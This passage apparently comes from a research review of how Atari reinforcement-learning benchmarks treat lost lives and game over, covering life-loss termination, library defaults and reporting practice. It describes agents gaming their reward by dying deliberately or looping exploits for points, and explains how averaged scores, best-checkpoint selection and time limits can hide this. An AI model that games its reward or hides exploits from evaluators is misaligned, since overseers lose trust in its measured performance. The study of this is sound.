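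Burda and colleagues therefore gave their network two value estimates, one for game rewards that stops at game over and one for curiosity that continues past it, and added them together. Compared with stopping both at game over, this increased the number of rooms the agents explored but left their average score about the same. It prevents the game-over cycle, but an agent with lives to spare could still gain by deliberately dying to return to the doors with the key, because that death doesn't end the game.

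Burda and colleagues' agents didn't avoid danger. Once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or moved in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay interesting because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In one game they examined, the bonus also spiked several times when the agent lost a life. An unfamiliar death can therefore be rewarding in itself, though these spikes don't show that the agent was trying to die.

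### Agents trained on human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hid the end signals for a different purpose, to make people's judgements the agent's only guidance. A person watched two clips of play, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on that reward. In seven Atari games, the agent received neither life-loss nor episode-end signals, so its training formed one continuous episode even though the game kept restarting.

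Another good reason to hide the signals in this setting is that comparing clips of equal length can't show whether a reward is positive or negative. Adding 5 to the reward at every step, for example, raises both totals equally. Without an end signal, this doesn't matter, because adding a constant c to every reward changes the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). With an end signal, a large constant would make the agent avoid death if it were positive and seek death if it were negative. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero, so with an end signal, an agent that expected only below-average rewards would have gained by dying.

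Even with the signals hidden, the human raters could penalise the agent for dying. Their instructions said that a clip showing a death was "definitely bad", and that jumping off the side in Q\*bert was "very bad". A rater who followed these instructions would have marked down the Q\*bert agent that jumped off the pyramid to lure Coily, despite the points it earned.

Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated evaluator, a program that chose whichever clip earned more game reward. A missed ball in Breakout costs no points, so the program alone would not have penalized it. They therefore replaced episode ends with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the program's choices. They don't explain the exception, but a likely reason is that Pong already subtracts a point for a missed ball, and a penalty at the end of the game would also punish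 the agent for winning.

The paper doesn't state the size of the penalty or make clear when it applied. If "episode ends" means game over, only the last death was penalized. The appendix also lists life-loss termination among the standard wrappers used for the Atari agents, which contradicts the paper's statement that the agents received no such signal. The wrapper may have applied only to the comparison agents trained on the real score, which would have given them information about deaths that the others lacked.

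Agents trained with the simulated evaluator performed nearly as well as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, and eventually in Seaquest and Q\*bert, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained with human feedback usually did about as well as those trained with simulated feedback, or slightly worse. These results show that agents can learn without an end signal, but not how the penalty affected their deaths.

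### The incentive to die under each treatment

We can compare these treatments using the earlier inequality. V is again the value of playing on, W is the value once play resumes, k is the number of steps until play resumes, and P is a penalty for the death.

| Treatment of a death | Dying pays when | What can still make dying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| End of the episode | 0 > V | Negative rewards for staying alive |
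| Ordinary event | γᵏ × W > V | A better position, a quicker restart or a new game |
| Event with a stated cost | γᵏ × W − P > V | The same, if the gain exceeds the cost |

In all three cases, the fatal move can earn points that make dying worthwhile. When death is an ordinary event, the agent's behavior depends on what follows it. A curious agent usually finds little of interest after a game over, but an agent rewarded for game points may find its easiest reward after a death.

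An explicit penalty for losing a life works only if it is large enough for the game. If losing each of three lives carries a penalty of 1, the cycle in the example earns 1 and loses 3, for a net loss of 2. But if the opening of the game offered five such rewards, each cycle would still gain 2. A very large penalty can cause other problems, as the Road Runner penalty experiment suggests.

### Continuing Atari training since 2025

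In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested what agents learn when game over doesn't end the task. They converted six Atari games into continuing tasks, with clipped rewards and a penalty of −1 for each lost life. For comparison, they trained agents on the same tasks but counted rewards only up to game over. They did ten training runs of 5 million steps for each combination of game and algorithm, then tested the trained agents on the continuing version for 10,000 steps.

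The table gives DQN's averages for the five games with lives.

| Game | Reward per 100 steps, trained across game overs | Reward per 100 steps, trained up to game over | Game overs, trained across them | Game overs, trained up to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2.11 | 1.99 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| Breakout | 3.10 | 3.31 | 77.8 | 29.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 14.32 | 12.58 | 54.1 | 32.2 |
| Seaquest | 8.47 | 4.55 | 24.8 | 10.6 |
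| Space Invaders | 4.13 | 3.66 | 24.2 | 12.8 |

Agents trained across game overs reached game over more often than the other agents in all five games and earned more reward per step in four. Wan and colleagues conclude that these agents choose actions that earn more reward even though this leads to more frequent resets. But dividing total reward by the number of game overs shows that they earned less per game in all five. They earned about 34 per game in Seaquest, compared with about 43 for the other agents, and about 13 in Beam Rider, compared with about 41.

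The result doesn't hold in every case. With another algorithm, SAC, the agents trained across game overs reached game over 64 times in Breakout, compared with 203 for the others. The counts also don't show that any death was deliberate, since riskier play would lead to more deaths too. Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100 only in simulated robot tasks, where it usually reduced the number of resets, often without lowering the other rewards.

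Training without end signals is also attractive for robots that play on a real screen, where no emulator reports the number of lives. In its *Research Directions* slides, Keen Technologies calls detecting the score and lives "the trickiest part" of its robot project. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system, in which a robot moves a joystick and watches the game through a camera. A marker beside the game shows whether the reward is +1, 0 or −1, but the paper describes no marker for a lost life or game over.

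The robot learned all six games it tried, in runs of five and a half hours each. Javed and colleagues measured average reward per step but didn't report how often it died. Two of the games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, are on Bellemare and colleagues' list of games with a score exploit, so a count of deaths would be useful for those two.

The company's slides also suggest making any game harder to explore by giving the reward only when the agent loses a life or the game ends. This could create a new incentive to die. Suppose the agent receives all the points from its current life when it dies. If it has 10 points and needs 50 steps to earn one more, then with a discount factor of 0.99, dying now is worth 10, while waiting is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 11, or about 6.7.

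## How could standard scoring hide deliberate deaths?

Researchers usually report an Atari agent's performance on each game as its average score over whole games. That average includes the points from every life but doesn't show how any life ended, so readers who see only the score can't tell whether the agent learned to die for points. If life-loss termination kept the agent from learning this, nobody finds out that such deaths would have raised its score.

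### An example with three lives

Suppose two policies play Road Runner with three lives each. Policy A finishes Level 1 on its first life and has 6,000 points when it dies on Level 2. It restarts there and earns 1,000 points on each of its other two lives. Policy B collects 5,000 points on Level 1, then dies on purpose to repeat part of the level. It earns 4,000 points on each of its other two lives and never reaches Level 2.

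| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-game score | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Average score per life | 2,667 | 4,333 |
| Score on the first life | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Highest level reached | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths on Level 1 | 0 | 3 |

A results table would list only the first row, where B leads by more than 60%. Averaging over lives instead of games doesn't change the order. The first-life score puts A ahead because it leaves out everything earned after a respawn. Because it ignores what an agent achieves on later lives, it is useful alongside the total but can't replace it.

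If the task is to score as many points as possible with three lives, B is better at it, and its higher total correctly shows that. The total misleads only readers who take it as a measure of how well the agent can play the levels.

### What averaging and selection remove

An average score can be far from the score of any individual game. The Q\*bert average of 263,242 points probably came from 22 games with low scores and eight with scores close to a million.

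Averages over separately trained agents have the same weakness. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, trained an agent called MEME six times on each of 57 games. In Kung-Fu Master it averaged 476,540 points, with a spread of 518,480, so at least one run must have found a way to score far more than the rest. With sticky actions, the average was 208,167 and the spread only 2,715, so the high-scoring method may have depended on exact timing. Kung-Fu Master is on Bellemare and colleagues' list of games with a score exploit, but we can't tell from the scores what the agents were doing.

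Many researchers also follow Mnih and colleagues in testing the agent at intervals during training and reporting the score of the best saved network. If a training run produced 200 saved networks, 190 that play like A and ten that play like B, they would choose one of the ten and report 13,000 points. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes before the agent reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. In this run, that average would usually be about 8,000.

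The concern about best-network scores was instability, not deliberate deaths. In the game Centipede, one agent reached a high score early in training and then lost the ability to do so. Reporting only the best network's score would have hidden that loss.

Scoring only the best network from training can also hide the exploit. Dying on Level 1 helps an agent that plays Level 2 badly. If the agent later masters Level 2, its best network will come from that later period, and readers won't be able to tell from the published score that the agent used to die on purpose. Scores from several points in training would help a little, since researchers could check for deliberate deaths around any sudden jump.

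The last step is to compare each score with a human's and combine the results across games. Kapturowski and colleagues give several summaries, including a mean that caps each game at 100% of the human score. Under that cap, an agent that narrowly beats the human by playing normally gets the same credit as one that scores fifty times as much from a loop. In an ordinary mean, the score from the loop could outweigh the scores from dozens of other games. In a median over 57 games, the loop has no effect unless it lifts that game from the lower half of the results to the upper half.

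### Training on lives and testing on whole games

DQN, Rainbow and IQN were all trained with life-loss termination and tested on whole games. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this unfair to agents trained without the life-loss signal. But in a game where some deaths lead to a higher score, the signal can put agents trained with it at a disadvantage.

An agent near the end of Level 1 has 5,000 points. Under life-loss termination, the 8,000 points that B earns on its next two lives don't count, while going on to Level 2 adds another 1,000, so the agent learns to play like A. It then scores 8,000 in a whole-game test, where B's strategy, which training discouraged, would have scored 13,000.

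Someone who compares the two totals might conclude that the life-loss signal makes agents worse at Road Runner, even though A gets further. Someone who sees only A might conclude that the game's scoring works as intended. The problem would then surface when another researcher trained an agent on the game without the signal.

A low score can also hide a deliberate death. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 may die early just to start its next life sooner, which lowers its final score. In a table of results, this looks like ordinary bad play.

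### Where the score recorder goes

The code that records scores is often a wrapper itself, and its position determines what it counts as an episode. If it is inside EpisodicLifeEnv, it records an episode only when the game is over. If it is outside, it also records one at every lost life.

For policy B, a recorder on the inside logs one score of 13,000. A recorder on the outside logs three scores of 5,000, 4,000 and 4,000, so a program that averages them reports 4,333. If one laboratory records A on the inside and another records B on the outside, A appears to win by 8,000 to 4,333. A recorder outside the reward-clipping wrapper introduces another error because it counts scoring events instead of points, so a pile of seed and a truck hit each add 1.

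The Stable-Baselines3 documentation warns that wrappers which change rewards or end episodes early can affect evaluation results. It advises applying the library's recorder, Monitor, to the game before any other wrapper. This produces correct whole-game scores but discards the score of each life. A researcher can keep those scores too by running a second recorder outside the other wrappers. The second recorder's log would be useful for finding deliberate deaths if it also marked which lives belonged to the same game.

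### Time limits

Mnih and colleagues stopped evaluation games after five minutes, as did Machado and colleagues. Later papers, including those on Rainbow and MEME, mostly allow 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues argue for no limit, but in practice set one of 100 hours. When they tested the same Rainbow agents under each rule, the agents beat the human world record in no games with a five-minute limit, in one with 30 minutes and in three without a limit.

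A limit on episode length matters most when an agent can repeat a loop that costs no lives, as is probably the case with the jumps in Q\*bert. For example, one agent might earn 500 points every 50 seconds for as long as it can play, while a normal player earns points steadily and loses the last life after ten minutes with 20,000.

| Time limit | Looping agent | Normal player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 10,000 |
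| 30 minutes | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 20,000 |

The loop looks like mediocre play under either of the usual limits, so it attracts no attention. If there were no limit, somebody would probably investigate the score it produces. Toromanoff and colleagues' rule, which stops an agent after five minutes without reward, wouldn't stop one that scores every 50 seconds.

If an agent stays in a loop for a very long time, the game's score counter can pass its highest value and restart from zero. Because the ALE calculates rewards from changes in the score, the agent may then receive a huge negative reward. Toromanoff and colleagues list this among the faults that harm evaluation.

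The Road Runner exploit depends less on the five-minute limit because each repeat uses up a life. Running through a level takes about 50 seconds, so two repeats of part of Level 1 fit easily.

### Sticky actions

Without added randomness, an Atari game gives the same result whenever the agent presses the same buttons on the same frames. To show that an algorithm can exploit this, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, which replays the best sequence of actions it has found and occasionally tries a change. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, more than twice DQN's 673. With sticky actions, which add randomness, the Brute's average fell to 148, while DQN's was 687.

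Starting each game with a random number of "do nothing" actions, as Mnih and colleagues did, is a weaker safeguard because the game is still predictable afterward. Machado and colleagues mention Q\*bert as a game where an agent can exploit bugs with a perfectly timed series of actions.

Sticky actions make exact timing unreliable. At the usual setting, a new action starts at least one frame late a quarter of the time and at least two frames late one time in sixteen. How much this hurts a loop depends on how precise the timing has to be.

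Suppose the jump in Q\*bert works only on one frame, and a mistimed jump loses a life and scores nothing. The agent starts with four lives and fails once in every four jumps, so it makes 16 jumps on average before the game ends. Twelve of them succeed, for 6,000 points. That is well below the 15,008 that A3C averaged with sticky actions in the 2016 table by Bellemare and colleagues, so training should favour normal play. If a jump one frame late also works, the agent makes 64 jumps on average, 60 of them successful, and scores 30,000 points, about twice A3C's average.

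The Q\*bert agent waited until Coily was next to it before jumping, so it was reacting to the screen and not replaying a fixed sequence. Sticky actions are much less effective against such behaviour. They would also do little to prevent the death in Road Runner if its "precise time" turned out to cover a stretch of road that takes a second or two to cross.

### What the published Road Runner scores can show

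The average Road Runner scores below come from Bellemare et al. and Kapturowski et al. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard benchmark, and MEME is a more efficient successor.

| Agent | Training frames | Without sticky actions | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 24,933 | 31,614 |
| A3C | 200 million | 41,059 | 36,934 |
| A3C+ | 200 million | 50,646 | 49,030 |
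| Agent57 | 1 billion | 25,303 | not reported |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 168,665 | not reported |
| MEME | 200 million | 447,833 | 515,838 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 399,512 | 543,316 |

None of these scores shows whether an agent died on purpose, but there is a limit to how much such deaths could have contributed. With three lives and no bonus lives, an agent can repeat part of Level 1 at most twice. Even if each repeat earned 10,000 points, which would take ten truck hits or a hundred piles of seed, the two would add only 20,000 points. That is nearly two thirds of DQN's score with sticky actions, but less than 4% of MEME's highest score.

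The beginner's exploit that Saunders and colleagues described therefore can't explain MEME's results. It could account for much of a score in the range of DQN, A3C or the early Agent57, but the 2016 table can't show whether it did, partly because it's unclear which of its columns used the life-loss signal.

MEME could at least have learned to die deliberately, because Kapturowski and colleagues trained it without the life-loss signal and let it choose among discount factors of up to 0.9997. Its games lasted at most 30 minutes, so with a mean score of 543,316 it averaged at least 300 points per second. Earning that from seed alone would take three piles every second for half an hour, while one truck hit every 3.3 seconds would also be enough. This makes it more likely that MEME relied on truck hits, which don't require dying.

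It scored higher with sticky actions than without them, although the difference at 200 million frames is within the spread between runs. Its behavior apparently didn't depend on pressing a button on one exact frame.

Comparing scores with the human record is no more informative, because an agent can score far below the best human and still get most of its points from an exploit. MEME's best average is about 27% of the record that Toromanoff and colleagues used, and Agent57's is about 8%.

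### What a more revealing report would record

The most useful addition would be a log that records, for each death, the game and life number, the level, the position on the level, what killed the player, the points earned on that life and the number of lives before and after. The life counts would also show whether the jumps in Q\*bert reduce the number of lives.

Deaths during evaluation are easier to interpret than deaths during training, when an agent takes random actions to explore. Kapturowski and colleagues measured MEME's scores using separate copies of the agent that always chose the action they rated highest. If one of these copies keeps dying at the same spot, random exploration isn't the cause.

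Location alone can't distinguish B from a clumsy agent, though, because a clumsy agent that never gets past Level 1 also loses all three lives there. Unlike the clumsy agent's log, B's would show deaths clustered at one place after it had collected 5,000 points, with 4,000 more points following each of the first two deaths. That pattern would justify the more demanding test of replaying the game from just before a death.

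Researchers have recorded this sort of information before. Saunders and colleagues counted deaths on Level 1 of Road Runner. For Montezuma's Revenge, Bellemare and colleagues read the current room number from the game's memory at every step to map the rooms each agent visited. They used the number only for analysis and did not give it to the agent. A researcher who found where Road Runner stores its level number could record it in the same way.

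*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) makes the search easier. It lists the objects in an Atari game with their positions and sizes, including displays such as the score and the number of lives. It finds objects either by their colours on the screen or by decoding the game's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues worked out what each byte means by matching its changes to objects on the screen and by altering bytes to see what moved.

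OCAtari's memory-based method keeps track of objects that briefly disappear from the screen when the player dies, so a log could still record whether the Coyote or a truck was next to the bird. The paper lists Road Runner among the games that OCAtari or an older tool covers at least in part, so anyone relying on OCAtari would first have to check that it identifies everything that can kill the bird.

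A newer option is to rebuild the games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games as open code that runs on graphics processors. Researchers can read the full state of the game at every step, including variables that the screen doesn't show. They can also change the rules, so they could remove the 500 points for luring Coily off the pyramid and retrain the agent. The collection includes Q\*bert but not Road Runner.

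JAXtari already has a version of Q\*bert without Coily, which suggests a quicker test that needs no retraining. Its developers measure how an agent's score changes in a modified game:

change = [(modified score − random score there) − (original score − random score)] / |original score − random score|

If random play scores close to zero, an agent whose score falls from 16,500 points to 1,000 when Coily is gone has a change of about −0.94. An agent that had been colouring cubes should do at least as well without an enemy.

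In the JAXtari experiments, agents' scores usually fell in modified games, even when the change made the game easier. A lower score in the version without Coily would therefore be a reason to inspect the agent's deaths, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had been dying deliberately.

The rebuilt game may also lack the bug. JAXtari's games are meant to play and train like the originals, but there is no guarantee that every rare quirk survives. If Q\*bert loses a life on every jump in the JAXtari version, the loop may disappear for reasons unrelated to the agent. JAXtari's standard training set-up also ends episodes at each lost life and leaves sticky actions off. A study of deliberate deaths would have to let episodes continue after a lost life, and should test with sticky actions both on and off.

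## Should benchmarks allow the life-loss signal?

Researchers who use the life-loss signal argue that it helps an agent learn and gives it information human players already have. Those who reject it argue that a test of general learning shouldn't depend on hints about particular games. Since 2018, the main published recommendations have been against using the signal, but some popular software still turns it on by default.

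### The case for the signal

The manuals for Stable-Baselines3 and EnvPool both say that ending episodes when a life is lost helps value estimation, but neither cites an experiment. The best early support comes from Roderick and colleagues, who saw faster learning in Breakout and Seaquest.

Roderick and colleagues also defend the signal on principle, writing that many people know losing a life is bad the first time they play an Atari game, so it seems reasonable to give the agent that information too. The argument is somewhat persuasive because, as Castro notes, most researchers now report an agent's score relative to a human's. The human tester had probably seen other games, while the agent starts with an untrained network.

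Life-loss termination teaches the agent something different from what a human player knows. Someone who misses the first ball in Breakout knows that this is a setback and that four balls remain. The agent's learning target gives no value to anything after the miss. A modest penalty for each death would be closer to the human's knowledge, because rewards after the respawn would still count.

Roderick and colleagues defend the stronger message by saying it is "difficult to imagine" situations in which the optimal policy would be to lose a life. Some of the documented deliberate deaths are weak counterexamples. The Q\*bert agent probably didn't lose any lives, and the death in Road Runner helped only an agent that was bad at Level 2, so it wasn't part of an optimal policy.

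Montezuma's Revenge is a better counterexample. Dying just after taking the first key can be the best move for an agent with lives to spare and a discount factor below one.

One defense of the life-loss signal is that deliberate deaths raise the score without advancing the purpose of the game. This is a good argument in Road Runner, where the object is to outrun the Coyote and an agent that keeps returning to Level 1 makes no progress. It fails in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player needs to carry the key to the doors and dying is a quick way to get there.

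### The case against

Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal to end episodes. They want to minimise game-specific information, and they question whether the life count is useful.

Their doubt about the signal's usefulness is the weaker reason, because the only evidence they cite is the anecdotal finding from Montezuma's Revenge, and later results show large gains in some other games.

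The objection that the life count is game-specific information is stronger. Someone has to work out where each game stores it, but the same is true of the score and the end of the game, and nobody proposes to remove the score. The score and the end of the game define the task, while the life count is a hint about how to do it. An agent that learns well from delayed consequences should discover for itself that losing a life reduces its future score, so giving it the life-loss signal removes part of the test.

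Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the life-loss signal gives the agent strong extra information, and that their method may be hard to extend to robots or more open-ended video games that don't provide it. Even in Atari they had to modify the ALE, because the interface they used provided the screen, the reward and the end of the game but not the number of lives.

Toromanoff and colleagues turned the recommendation into a rule. Their benchmark, SABER, lists life information as "Not allowed" in its table of required settings, and the rule covers both training and testing. They argue that the signal is game-specific knowledge and that it is unfair to compare agents that have it with agents that don't.

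Fairness alone doesn't justify banning the life-loss signal, since giving it to every agent would be just as fair. The case for a ban also depends on the argument about general learning. SABER applies that argument consistently by requiring agents to choose from all 18 joystick actions, even in games where only a few have any effect. Dopamine applies it less consistently, because it turns the life-loss signal off but gives the agent only the useful actions.

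Clark and colleagues object that results with and without life information aren't comparable, and their appendix shows how large the difference can be. Their agent scored 130,348 in Q\*bert with life information and 42,927 without it. In Battle Zone, it scored 445,827 with the information and 168,340 without it. In Double Dunk, which has no lives, it scored 23 either way.

The same tables show how a comparison can mislead when only one agent uses life information. Clark and colleagues compare their agent with PQN, a faster algorithm whose published results use life information. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, PQN's interquartile mean over five games was 3.86. Their agent, with half as many frames, scored 7.74 without life information and 12.18 with it. Its score is therefore about twice PQN's when only PQN uses life information, and about three times PQN's when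 both agents do.

Clark and colleagues don't always follow their own advice. Another table compares their agent, trained without life information, with Fast and Efficient Rainbow, which they cite as an example of work that uses that information. The difference probably helps Fast and Efficient Rainbow, so it doesn't undermine their claim to have beaten that agent, but it makes the size of their lead uncertain.

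### What the benchmark is for

Part of the disagreement is about what Atari scores are meant to show. A researcher who wants the strongest possible Breakout player has no reason to withhold a useful signal like life loss, and could even choose the termination rule separately for each game. But researchers should withhold it if they want to know whether an algorithm could learn an unfamiliar task, because the next task may not have a life counter.

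Castro takes the second view of the benchmark's purpose. He writes that if the only goal were to play Atari games well, the ALE may have outlived its usefulness, but that academic benchmarks "exist to advance science".

People also disagree about whether the score or the designer's intent defines success. The deaths in Road Runner are legitimate play if only the score matters, and life-loss termination is then a flaw because it hides points the agent could have earned. But if success means playing as the designer intended, those deaths are failures, and the signal looks like a simple way to prevent them.

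Life-loss termination is not a very good way to make agents play as the designer intended, however. It wouldn't stop a Road Runner agent from endlessly luring the Coyote in front of trucks, and it probably wouldn't stop the loop in Q\*bert either. Researchers also still evaluate the agent by its score, so it gets no credit for playing as intended. A benchmark meant to test for intended play should measure it, for example by counting the levels an agent completes.

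Machado and colleagues accept that a higher score doesn't necessarily indicate AI progress, but they use the score because it is the most common measure. Removing the life-loss signal doesn't solve that problem and may give agents more ways to exploit the score.

Castro values Atari games partly because professional designers made them for people to enjoy. Researchers who design their own test environments can build in their own biases or write faulty reward functions. Life-loss termination brings back some of that bias because it adds a researcher's judgement about how the game should be played. But a scoring system made for people can also be a faulty reward for an agent, as Road Runner shows. Its designers had little reason to worry about a player who would keep repeating the first level for points.

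For a benchmark of general learning, the better rule is to end training episodes only at game over and to put results that use the life-loss signal in a separate, clearly labelled category. This keeps the signal out of the main comparison but still lets researchers study it.

Castro's recommendation is more permissive. He asks researchers to state explicitly how their software defines the task, and says he doesn't intend his discussion of the settings to be prescriptive. Readers can then see that two scores come from different tasks, but finding out what either agent would have scored on the other's task requires training the agents again.

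In 2019, the computing time needed to train under both termination rules was a serious obstacle. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor to train an agent on a single game, or more than a year for the full set of games. Clark and colleagues can train an agent on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop computer. Delfosse and colleagues used the rebuilt games in *JAXtari* to train agents on twice as many frames in less than an hour on one data-centre processor. Many researchers can now train under both rules and report both scores.

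### What the software does by default

Many of the older scores that researchers use for comparison come from agents that had the signal. In the paper that introduced Dopamine, Castro and colleagues compare the library's defaults with the settings of four published agents:

| Agent or library | End of a training episode | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Lost life | No |
| C51 | Lost life | No |
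| Rainbow | Lost life | No |
| IQN | Lost life | No |
| Dopamine's defaults | Game over | Yes |

Castro and colleagues also ran their versions of these agents five times on each of 60 games under Dopamine's defaults and released the results. Someone who trains a new agent without the signal can therefore compare it with these results rather than the original scores. Some of the agents differ from the published ones, though. Dopamine's Rainbow, for example, includes only three of the original's six improvements.

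The default differs among other popular libraries. The table draws on the documentation for Gymnasium, EnvPool and Stable-Baselines3, ALE's *Vector Environment Guide* for release 0.11.0, and Castro's description of CleanRL.

| Software | Setting | Life-loss termination by default |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium's Atari wrapper | `terminal_on_life_loss` | Off |
| ALE's vector environments | `episodic_life` | Off |
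| EnvPool | `episodic_life` | Off |
| Stable-Baselines3 | `terminal_on_life_loss` | On |
| CleanRL | Uses Stable-Baselines3's wrappers | On |

Gymnasium's documentation notes that Machado and colleagues don't recommend the life-loss setting. EnvPool leaves `zero_discount_on_life_loss` off by default. Castro, whose paper uses several of these libraries' options, calls the disagreement over defaults frustrating.

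A library that leaves life-loss termination off doesn't necessarily follow the other recommendations from 2018. ALE's vector environments and EnvPool also leave sticky actions off and give the agent a reduced set of actions. In a paper, "default settings" alone could therefore refer to any of several combinations.

Under the default setting in Stable-Baselines3, a reset after a lost life continues the same game. The documentation warns that this can be confusing when evaluating an agent, and it advises users who want every reset to start a new game to turn the setting off.

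### What recent papers do

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ on whether to use the life-loss signal. Clark and colleagues trained their main agent without it and reported this clearly in their table of settings, which lists both ending the episode at a lost life and passing life information to the agent as "False".

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play, and ends a training episode whenever the agent loses a life. Its appendix calls this the "standard Atari convention". The description fits DQN and many of its successors, but Machado and colleagues recommended the opposite as a standard.

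The experiments in that paper ran the ALE through Gymnasium and prepared the screens with Stable-Baselines3's wrapper. The two libraries have opposite defaults for life loss, so naming only Gymnasium would have misled readers. The appendix states the rule for life loss. It also specifies that the game returned unclipped rewards and the replay memory stored only their signs. The benchmark's name, Atari-100K, indicates how long the agent trained but not what happened when it lost a life.

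*JAXtari* (October 2026) also uses life-loss termination. In the main text, Delfosse and colleagues write that they follow standard Atari training conventions, such as frame skipping, frame stacking and image size. They mention only in the appendix that a lost life ends the episode and that sticky actions are off.

Delfosse and colleagues chose these settings to match CleanRL's, so that agents would learn under the same rules in the rebuilt games and in the ALE. This makes the comparison fair. But Delfosse and colleagues also want to help researchers discover the shortcuts that agents learn, and the settings are less suitable for that because a search would miss any shortcuts that bring reward only after a respawn.

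JAXtari's rebuilt games include a version of Beam Rider with only one life and a version of Alien with extra lives. A researcher could train agents on versions with different numbers of lives and see whether they start to die deliberately when they have lives to spare.

Some recent work follows neither convention. Wan and colleagues, for example, penalised each lost life and let the task continue past game over.

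These papers show that a reader can't infer how a paper treats lives from the year, the benchmark or a phrase such as "standard preprocessing". There are too few of them to show which convention is more common.

### What a paper needs to state

Castro recommends publishing the code, the library versions and a full list of settings, along with the discount factors for training and evaluation. For scores in games with lives, a paper should include at least the following:

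- **Learning target:** whether rewards after a lost life count, and whether rewards after game over count.
- **What the game does next:** whether it continues after a lost life or starts again with all lives.
- **Other life information:** whether the agent receives a penalty for dying or can read the life count.
- **Software:** the library, its version and the exact wrapper settings.
- **Evaluation:** whether a score covers one life or a whole game, the time limit, and whether the code records the score before or after reward clipping.
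- **Other conditions:** the discount factor, sticky actions, the set of available actions and the number of training frames.

A setting's name isn't enough to identify how life loss is handled, because `terminal_on_life_loss` works differently in Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, and a bug fix changed what `episodic_life` does in the ALE.

A clear statement can be short: "In training, a lost life set the terminal flag, but the game continued. We gave no penalty for dying. Evaluation scores are unclipped totals for whole games of up to 30 minutes." The remaining details can go in the table of settings.

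The paper should give the same information for every score it takes from earlier work. If an older agent had the life-loss signal and the new one didn't, the authors should retrain one of them or mark the difference beside the score. They should also report each game separately.
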